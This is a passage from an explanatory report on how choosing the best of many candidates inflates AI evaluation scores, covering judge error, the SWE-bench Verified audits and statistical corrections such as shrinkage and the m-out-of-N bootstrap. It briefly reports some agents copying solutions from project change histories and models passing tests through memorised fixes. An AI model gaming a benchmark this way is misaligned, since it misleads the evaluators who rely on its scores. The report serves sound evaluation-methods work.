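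An evaluator therefore needs to remeasure a judge's error rates when the target model changes. For judges that give numerical scores, adjusting the threshold may be enough. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 such judges accepted more wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models than from the smaller one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine judges accepted more wrong answers from the larger model.

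### Leaked tasks, faulty tests and exploited graders

Capability benchmarks also have systematic errors. A model may have seen the tasks in training, the tests may reject correct work or accept incorrect work, and an agent may find a way to pass without solving the problem. All three can affect scores on SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks, which take programming tasks from public software projects.

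OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

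The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were unusually hard, but it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. By comparison, Xu and colleagues estimated that selection luck inflated the leader's score by only 0.9 points.

OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test because it may know details that the test requires but the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the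 later software version that introduced it.

If solving any of the 82 faulty tasks requires such knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. Near that ceiling, choosing the top model may favour the one that remembers the most. Scoring the leader on a held-out half of the tasks, as Xu and colleagues did, would not reveal this, because both halves come from the same public sources.

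Some agents can look up the answer. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes any history dated after each task and blocks network access. These measures stop an agent from looking up the solution during the test, but they can't remove what it learned in training.

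### Checks that don't share the same error

The right check depends on the suspected error. The table shows which kinds of retest can reveal each one.

| Cause of the wrong score | New responses to the same tasks | New tasks, same kind of grading | Same responses, different judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in the responses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tasks seen in training | No | Yes, if the tasks are really new | No |
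| Responses that fool the judge | No | Usually not | Yes, unless it makes the same mistake |
| Tests that reject correct work | No | Only if the new tests are better | Yes |

**A second judge of a different kind** is usually the check that needs the fewest resources. A tester can use it to rescore the winner's saved responses, but still has to find out which judge is right wherever the two disagree. The second judge should work differently, for instance by running a program instead of reading it, because Iyengar's results show that another language model may share many of the first one's mistakes. A judge that does well on one subject can do badly on another. One combined scoring system picked correct answers to 86–93% of the mathematics problems but only about 43% of the GPQA questions, worse than a single call to a language-model judge.

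**Human experts** can recognize mistakes that nobody anticipated. In the example with 200 prompts, reading ten of the winner's flagged answers would expose the problem, because about nine of them would be harmless. The expert should also check some rejected answers, or the review will miss real successes. But expert time is expensive, and experts disagree.

METR (2026), an AI research organisation, measured the value and the noise of expert review. Four maintainers of software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. To correct for this noise, METR divided the approval rates for AI changes by 0.68, so that 34% counts as 50%. The models still scored on average 24 percentage points lower in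 these reviews than on the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower before the correction.

Only part of that gap is error in the tests. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which the tests were not designed to measure, and the AI agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback as a human developer would. Other rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which makes them closer to a screener's false positives. METR had maintainers review changes that failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of 27 tasks. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was small and OpenAI had chosen tasks that a strong model often failed.

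**A newly written task set** can show whether a model has memorized the old one. Building it takes skilled work, and models may be trained on it once it becomes public. New tasks may also be harder, so a drop in one model's score doesn't prove that its old score was inflated. Comparing several models on both sets helps, because an increase in difficulty should lower all their scores.

New tasks can have faults too. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A review assisted by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, while a separate review with five engineers per task identified 249. The reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers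 judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they may have missed other broken tasks.

A less expensive option is to rescore models on the tasks that survive an audit. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that leaderboards should publish audit results, checks for leaked tasks and a second score on any cleaner subset. The auditors should choose that subset without looking at which models it helps, and they should also audit tasks that models pass. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding overly strict tests but likely to miss overly lenient ones.

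**A check of the real outcome** comes closest to what users care about. METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, when the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Such studies take so long that newer models may have replaced the ones tested, and the results also depend on how people use the tools. For jailbreaks, a tester can run a malicious program on an isolated computer but can't safely follow instructions for making a weapon, so expert review is usually the strongest check available for those instructions.

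## Correcting a winning score by calculation

Retesting the winner may be impossible because the provider has withdrawn the model, the developer has used up the test items, or the reader has only a published table of scores. A calculation can still estimate how much of the winning score was luck. It can't detect systematic errors, such as a judge's leniency, because they affect every score it uses.

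The available methods need different information.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Every candidate's score and number of trials | The expected true rate of each candidate |
| Subtracting the expected maximum | The winner's score, its standard error and the number of candidates | A rough corrected score |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | Every candidate's result on every task | The average inflation of the top place |
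| Conditional inference | The winner's and runner-up's scores and their standard errors | A corrected estimate and an interval |

### Shrinkage from the scores themselves

In the example with 200 attack prompts, the tester knew that the true rates followed a Beta(1,9) distribution. In practice the tester has to estimate the distribution from the scores, which vary more than the true rates because of noise. To apply shrinkage, the tester calculates how much spread the noise alone would cause and treats the rest as real differences.

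Suppose every candidate gets n tries. Let p̄ be the average success rate over all the candidates and V the variance of their observed rates. Then

variance of the true rates = (n × V − p̄ × (1 − p̄)) / (n − 1)

M = p̄ × (1 − p̄) / (variance of the true rates) − 1

expected true rate = (successes + M × p̄) / (n + M)

The correction is equivalent to adding M extra tries, at the average success rate, to each candidate's record. For the 200 prompts, p̄ would be about 10% and V about 0.0164, which gives a true variance of 0.0082 and an M of 10. Ten extra tries at a 10% success rate add one success, so six out of ten becomes seven out of twenty, or 35%, as before.

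This is the *beta-binomial* model, in which the true rates follow a beta distribution and the counts have binomial noise. Xu and colleagues fit it more precisely, by searching numerically for the beta distribution that makes the observed counts most probable.

For averages such as accuracy, the normal model needs only h², which equals 1 − e²/V, or 0 if that is negative. When candidates answer the same items, e should include only the noise that differs between them. Hu and Tang calculate e² by subtracting one candidate's score from another's on each item, taking the variance of these differences, halving it and dividing by the number of items. A hard item lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out in the subtraction.

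Shrinkage can change the ranking when candidates have had different numbers of tries. Under the Beta(1,9) distribution, a prompt that succeeds in three of three tries has an expected success rate of 31%, while one that succeeds in 12 of 20 has an expected rate of 43%. If all candidates have had the same number of tries, shrinkage changes only the reported rates.

A small group of candidates gives a poor estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the standard error of V is about 10% of its value with 200 candidates but 71% with five.

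A more flexible version does not assume any particular distribution of true rates. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a formula that Robbins first reported in 1956:

expected true rate = score + e² × (slope of the log density of scores at that score)

The density of scores falls towards the top, so its slope there is negative and the formula lowers high scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the earlier one with h². *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists apply the formula, estimating the density by sorting the scores into bins of equal width. The estimate is least certain at the top, where few scores lie near the winning one.

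### Why winning needs no extra correction

If the tester uses the right distribution of true rates, called the *prior*, shrinkage needs no further adjustment for the candidate having won. In the earlier example, six successes in ten tries imply an expected rate of 35% whether or not the prompt had the top score, because once the tester knows the prior, the other prompts' scores add no information about that prompt's rate. Subtracting the expected maximum as well would correct for the same luck twice.

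García Rasines's lecture notes *Selective Inference* describe this immunity to selection as the traditional Bayesian view, but add that it is not so clear-cut. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also questions it. A lot depends on what the tester left out. Leaving out other prompts does no harm if the prior is already known from elsewhere, but leaving out some of the winner's own tries does. Suppose a tester runs one prompt in twenty batches of ten and publishes only the best batch, which has six successes. The reader's calculation would still give 35%, but the expected true rate is about 27%.

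### What a wrong prior does

The expected rate depends heavily on how much the true rates vary. Suppose a tester sees six successes in ten tries and assumes an average rate of 10%. With M = 5, which means the true rates are widely spread, the expected rate is 43%. It falls to 35% with M = 10 and 18% with M = 50.

A prior can also be wrong because it describes a different group. Shrinkage assumes that the candidates are *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing known before the test sets some of them apart. *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings* (Zhao, Lee and Barnes, 2010) warns that shrinkage can give erratic and misleading results if this assumption isn't checked.

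In pilot runs on TREC with the smaller of their two main models, Hu and Tang estimated that the first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction raised accuracy by 5.6 points on average, and that later rewrites lowered it by 9.4. A single prior for both stages would pull the estimated scores of good first rewrites down much too far, so they used a separate prior for each.

Even these priors were unreliable when applied to new runs. They predicted the average overstatement of first-round gains almost exactly, but only because errors in different settings cancelled out. With 16 items, the smaller model's first-round gains were overstated by 1.9 points on TREC, where the prediction was 5.9, and by 12.9 points on Banking77, where the prediction was 7.0. Each observed overstatement is an average over only four to six accepted changes, so chance may explain some of the gap.

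Using the pilot priors to decide which rewrites to accept did not help either. With 16 items, the final instructions were 2.1 points worse on average than when any measured gain was accepted, although that difference could be due to chance. On GSM8K they were 5.7 points worse, and the prior for that task came from a single pilot run.

### Shrinkage within one round and over a whole loop

Shrinkage worked well for comparing rewrites within a single round. Hu and Tang estimated h² from the results of the current and earlier rounds and used it to shrink the winner's lead over the other rewrites. With 16 items, the unshrunk leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought the average lead within 0.6 points of the average on fresh items. Estimates of h² from single runs had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, so the correction for any one winner could be far off. The loops in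 these tests had also selected their instructions on 256 items, which avoided the worst effects of reusing a tiny test set.

Hu and Tang then added up the shrunken gains over whole loops that selected on 16 items. Shrinkage cut the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7, but with the simple acceptance rule, the remaining errors for individual combinations of model and task ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage removed too much on TREC, where the first rewrites were large real improvements, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. On those two tasks, the current instruction had accumulated luck on the reused items, which shifted the measured gains of all the new rewrites together, so comparing the rewrites with one another couldn't reveal the error.

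The corrected gains had a root-mean-square error of 10.7 points. The audit described earlier matched that with 16 unused items (32 evaluations) and roughly halved it with 64. Shrinkage is therefore worth using on an old log that nobody can extend, but a small audit is more accurate if the model can still be run.

### Subtracting the expected maximum

A reader who has only the winner's score and the number of candidates, K, can subtract e × κ, the average amount that luck adds to the best of K scores. This assumes that the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent. If either assumption is wrong, the corrected score can be further from the truth than the original. In the fifty-prompt example, the method subtracts 10.3 points. If the prompts share their test items and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the winner's score is only 3.3 points too high, so the corrected score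 is 7 points too low.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* found this problem in real prompts. Its pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. It estimated this effective number of candidates in two ways. One was a *participation ratio*, which in its usual form is

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

where the eigenvalues come from a matrix of how the prompts' results vary together. The ratio is K if the results are unrelated and equally variable, and 1 if they all rise and fall together. The other method started from the observed inflation and worked back to the number of independent prompts that would produce it.

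Prompts written by a language model overlapped the most. Their effective number was 2% to 4% of their actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for hand-written prompts and for paraphrases and mutations. Part of this difference may come from group size. Adding more equally correlated prompts raises the effective number very little, so a larger group will have a lower percentage.

The preprint compared six ways of reporting the winner's score. Correcting for the actual number of prompts overshot so badly that it was worse than no correction. Correcting for the effective number gave less bias and better intervals than correcting for the actual number, and no other method had a lower mean squared error.

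An effective number is safe to use only in the formula it was estimated for. As noted earlier, 3.5 independent prompts can't produce the 8.8-point inflation that the same preprint measured. One possible reason is that its correction uses an upper bound on the expected maximum. For 3.5 candidates, the usual bound, e × √(2 ln K), gives 1.6 standard errors, while the actual expected maximum is about 0.9. Different definitions of the effective number can also give different values. Fifty equally good prompts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 have a participation ratio of 3.8, but they inflate the top score about as much as eleven independent prompts.

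Most readers can't calculate the effective number of candidates, because it requires item-by-item results. They can still use the actual number of candidates to calculate e × κ, which gives a rough upper limit on the average inflation. That limit can be too low if the noise is heavy-tailed or a search has learned from the test items.

### Resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark has

If a leaderboard publishes every model's result on every task, a reader can estimate the inflation without assuming a distribution of true rates or independent errors. Xu and colleagues use the *m-out-of-N bootstrap*, where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark and m is a smaller number:

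1. Draw m tasks at random from the N, allowing repeats, and keep all the models' results on each one.
2. Find the model with the highest score on this sample.
3. Subtract that model's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N).

In symbols,

estimated inflation = √(m/N) × average of (sample winner's score on the sample − the same model's score on all N tasks)

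The sample stands in for the benchmark, and the full benchmark stands in for an unlimited supply of tasks. Drawing whole tasks preserves the correlation between models' scores. The last step is necessary because smaller samples are noisier, so luck inflates their winning scores more than it inflates the winning score on the full benchmark.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, but that underestimates how much luck raised the winning score when the leading models are nearly tied. Suppose two models are equally good and one is a point ahead on 500 tasks by chance. A bootstrap treats the observed scores as the truth, so the model that is ahead wins too often in samples of 500 tasks. Smaller samples are noisier, so the one-point lead matters less and the two models win closer to equally often, as they would on new tasks.

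If the number of tasks per sample, m, is too small, noise hides real differences between models. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9 for a benchmark of N tasks, which is 268 when N is 500. They simulated two models whose true scores were half a point apart. The winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.22. For two models 10 points apart, the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the method still subtracted 0.18. It subtracted 0.82 from the same winner's score when each sample had 41 tasks.

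Two larger checks support the method. The first is the half-split test described earlier, in which the correction cut the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Results varied across benchmarks. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the correction left 3.2 points of a 7.8-point error. On Tau2's airline tasks, it appeared to subtract 1.6 points too much, though that figure is uncertain because there are so few tasks.

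The second check used 100 simulated benchmarks with known true scores, modelled on SWE-bench Verified. It also compared the method with other corrections.

| Correction | Average error of the winner's score (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Beta-binomial shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
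| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Sample splitting here means picking a winner on a random half of the tasks, measuring how far its score drops on the other half, averaging the drop over 200 splits and scaling the result to the full benchmark. It removed almost all the bias, but its correction varied more from one benchmark to the next. All the root-mean-square errors stayed above 1.5 points, because a calculation can remove the average effect of selection but can't determine how much luck raised a particular winner's score.

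Shrinkage removed only 22% of the bias, probably because its prior was wrong near the top. The 173 models range from very weak to very strong, so the fitted beta distribution is wide and implies that nearly all differences are real. But the top few models are nearly tied, and their order depends largely on luck.

On real leaderboards, the estimated correction can depend on m, the number of tasks per sample. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, it ranged from 1.1 points with m = 268 to 1.9 with m = 12. For the combined LiveBench tasks, where one model is clearly ahead, it ranged from 0.1 to 2.6 points. When there is a clear leader, the simulations favour the larger samples and smaller corrections.

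The estimate can also help a benchmark's designers decide how many tasks to write. If the leading models were exactly tied, reducing the average inflation on SWE-bench Verified to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks.

The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks. It uses the models' existing responses, so it can't show how much the scores would change if the models answered again. It also doesn't correct for leaked tasks, for developers who adapt their models to the leaderboard, or for variants they tested but never submitted.

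### Intervals for a candidate that won

In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) develop estimates and confidence intervals that account for selection, and illustrate them with a choice among job-training programs. Their conditional method finds the true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed score, given that the candidate won.

To win, a candidate must beat the runner-up. Let X be the winner's score, R the runner-up's score and e the standard error. If the errors are independent and normal, a winner with true rate t would score above X with probability

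Φ((t − X) / e) / Φ((t − R) / e)

where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. The corrected estimate is the value of t that makes this probability one half. It is *median-unbiased*, meaning that it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The values of t that make the probability 0.025 and 0.975 are the ends of a 95% interval.

In the fifty-prompt example, the winner scored 80% with a standard error of 4.6 points. The results depend on how close the runner-up was.

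| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 74% | 41% to 88% |
| 75% | 79% | 63% to 89% |
| 70% | 80% | 70% to 89% |

With the same standard error, the ordinary interval would run from 71% to 89%. The correction hardly matters when the runner-up is 10 points behind, but the corrected interval is almost useless when the gap is only two points. Even a poor prompt sometimes wins by luck, usually by a small margin, so a narrow win is compatible with a very low true rate.

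An alternative is to make the interval wide enough to hold for all fifty prompts at once, and therefore for whichever one wins. That takes 3.3 standard errors on each side, or 65% to 95% here. This interval doesn't get wider in near ties, but it is unnecessarily wide for a clear winner. Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid of this interval and the conditional one. The hybrid is valid on average over the candidates that might have won, while the conditional interval is valid for each possible winner separately.

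*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulated A/B tests (randomized comparisons of two or more options). The hybrid intervals were wider than necessary. When the options were similar, the least biased estimate of the winner's true value came from *cross-fitting*, which means choosing the winner on one part of the data, measuring it on another, then swapping the parts and averaging the results. But the uncorrected score was best if the options differed greatly.

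Berman and colleagues recommend choosing which option to adopt by taking the highest uncorrected score. A bias correction generally makes an estimate more variable and can leave a manager unable to tell whether a new option beats the existing one.

### Where the screening conditions hold

A drug library is close to ideal for shrinkage. It contains thousands of compounds, so the spread of the scores is easy to estimate. Most compounds are inactive, so their readings show the noise, including any heavy tails. Each compound has its own well, so the errors left after normalisation are mostly independent. Screeners also fix the library in advance and record every reading. They still prefer to measure again, however. These corrections are best developed in genetics, where a scan also tests a huge number of mostly weak candidates.

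The closest AI equivalent is a large, fixed set of attack prompts that a tester tries separately against one request, logging every result. The beta-binomial model suits this case well if the prompts differ enough to count as separate candidates. Two hundred prompts made by lightly editing ten templates provide little more information about how templates differ than ten prompts would.

Testing prompts on the same questions causes a different problem, because their errors are not independent. *The projack*, which describes a correction for genomic studies, notes that most research on estimating many values at once assumes independent errors. A reader who makes that assumption here will overestimate the noise in the differences between the prompts' scores and shrink the winning score too much. Item-by-item results correct this overestimate, but they don't remove the error that all the prompts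 share.

An adaptive search violates the model's assumptions more severely. Later candidates come from a different distribution than earlier ones, as in Hu and Tang's pilot runs, and some may overfit the test items. A larger log of the same search doesn't solve either problem.

Leaving out low scores can ruin the calculation even when the test itself was sound. Suppose the tester with 200 attack prompts publishes only the eleven or so that succeeded at least four times. Their scores average about 46% and vary less than they would from noise alone. A reader who applied the beta-binomial formula to these scores would conclude that the prompts were equally good and estimate a 46% success rate for each. With the full set of scores, the reader would estimate an average of about 28% for these prompts, and 35% for one with six successes.

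### Checking a published best-of-many score

A reader can judge a published winner in a few steps:

1. Look for a score from trials that took place after the authors chose the winner. If there is one, use it.
2. Find the number of candidates and the number of trials for each, including candidates that the authors dropped or never published. If these are missing, no calculation can correct the score.
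3. Multiply the standard error by κ for that number of candidates, which gives a rough upper limit on the average inflation.
4. Compare the limit with the claimed improvement. If the improvement is much larger, luck is unlikely to explain it.
5. If the authors give all the scores, shrink the winner's. If they give results for every task, use the m-out-of-N bootstrap.

Suppose a paper reports that the best of thirty prompts scored 74% on 200 questions, while a standard prompt chosen in advance scored 68%. The standard error of the winner's score is 3.1 points and κ is 2.04 for thirty candidates, so the limit is 2.04 × 3.1 = 6.3 points, and luck could account for the whole six-point gain.

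According to an appendix, the thirty scores average 66%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. At 66% accuracy the noise has a standard error of 3.35 points, so h² is 0.45 and the winner's expected accuracy is about 70%. This estimate assumes that each prompt was tested on different questions. If all the prompts were tested on the same questions and shared half of the noise variance, h² would be 0.72 and the winner's expected accuracy about 72%. The likely gain over the standard prompt is therefore two to four points rather than six.

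Even a retest might not show whether such a small gain is real. If the two prompts get different results on 15% of questions, the difference between their scores on 200 new questions has a standard error of 2.7 points.
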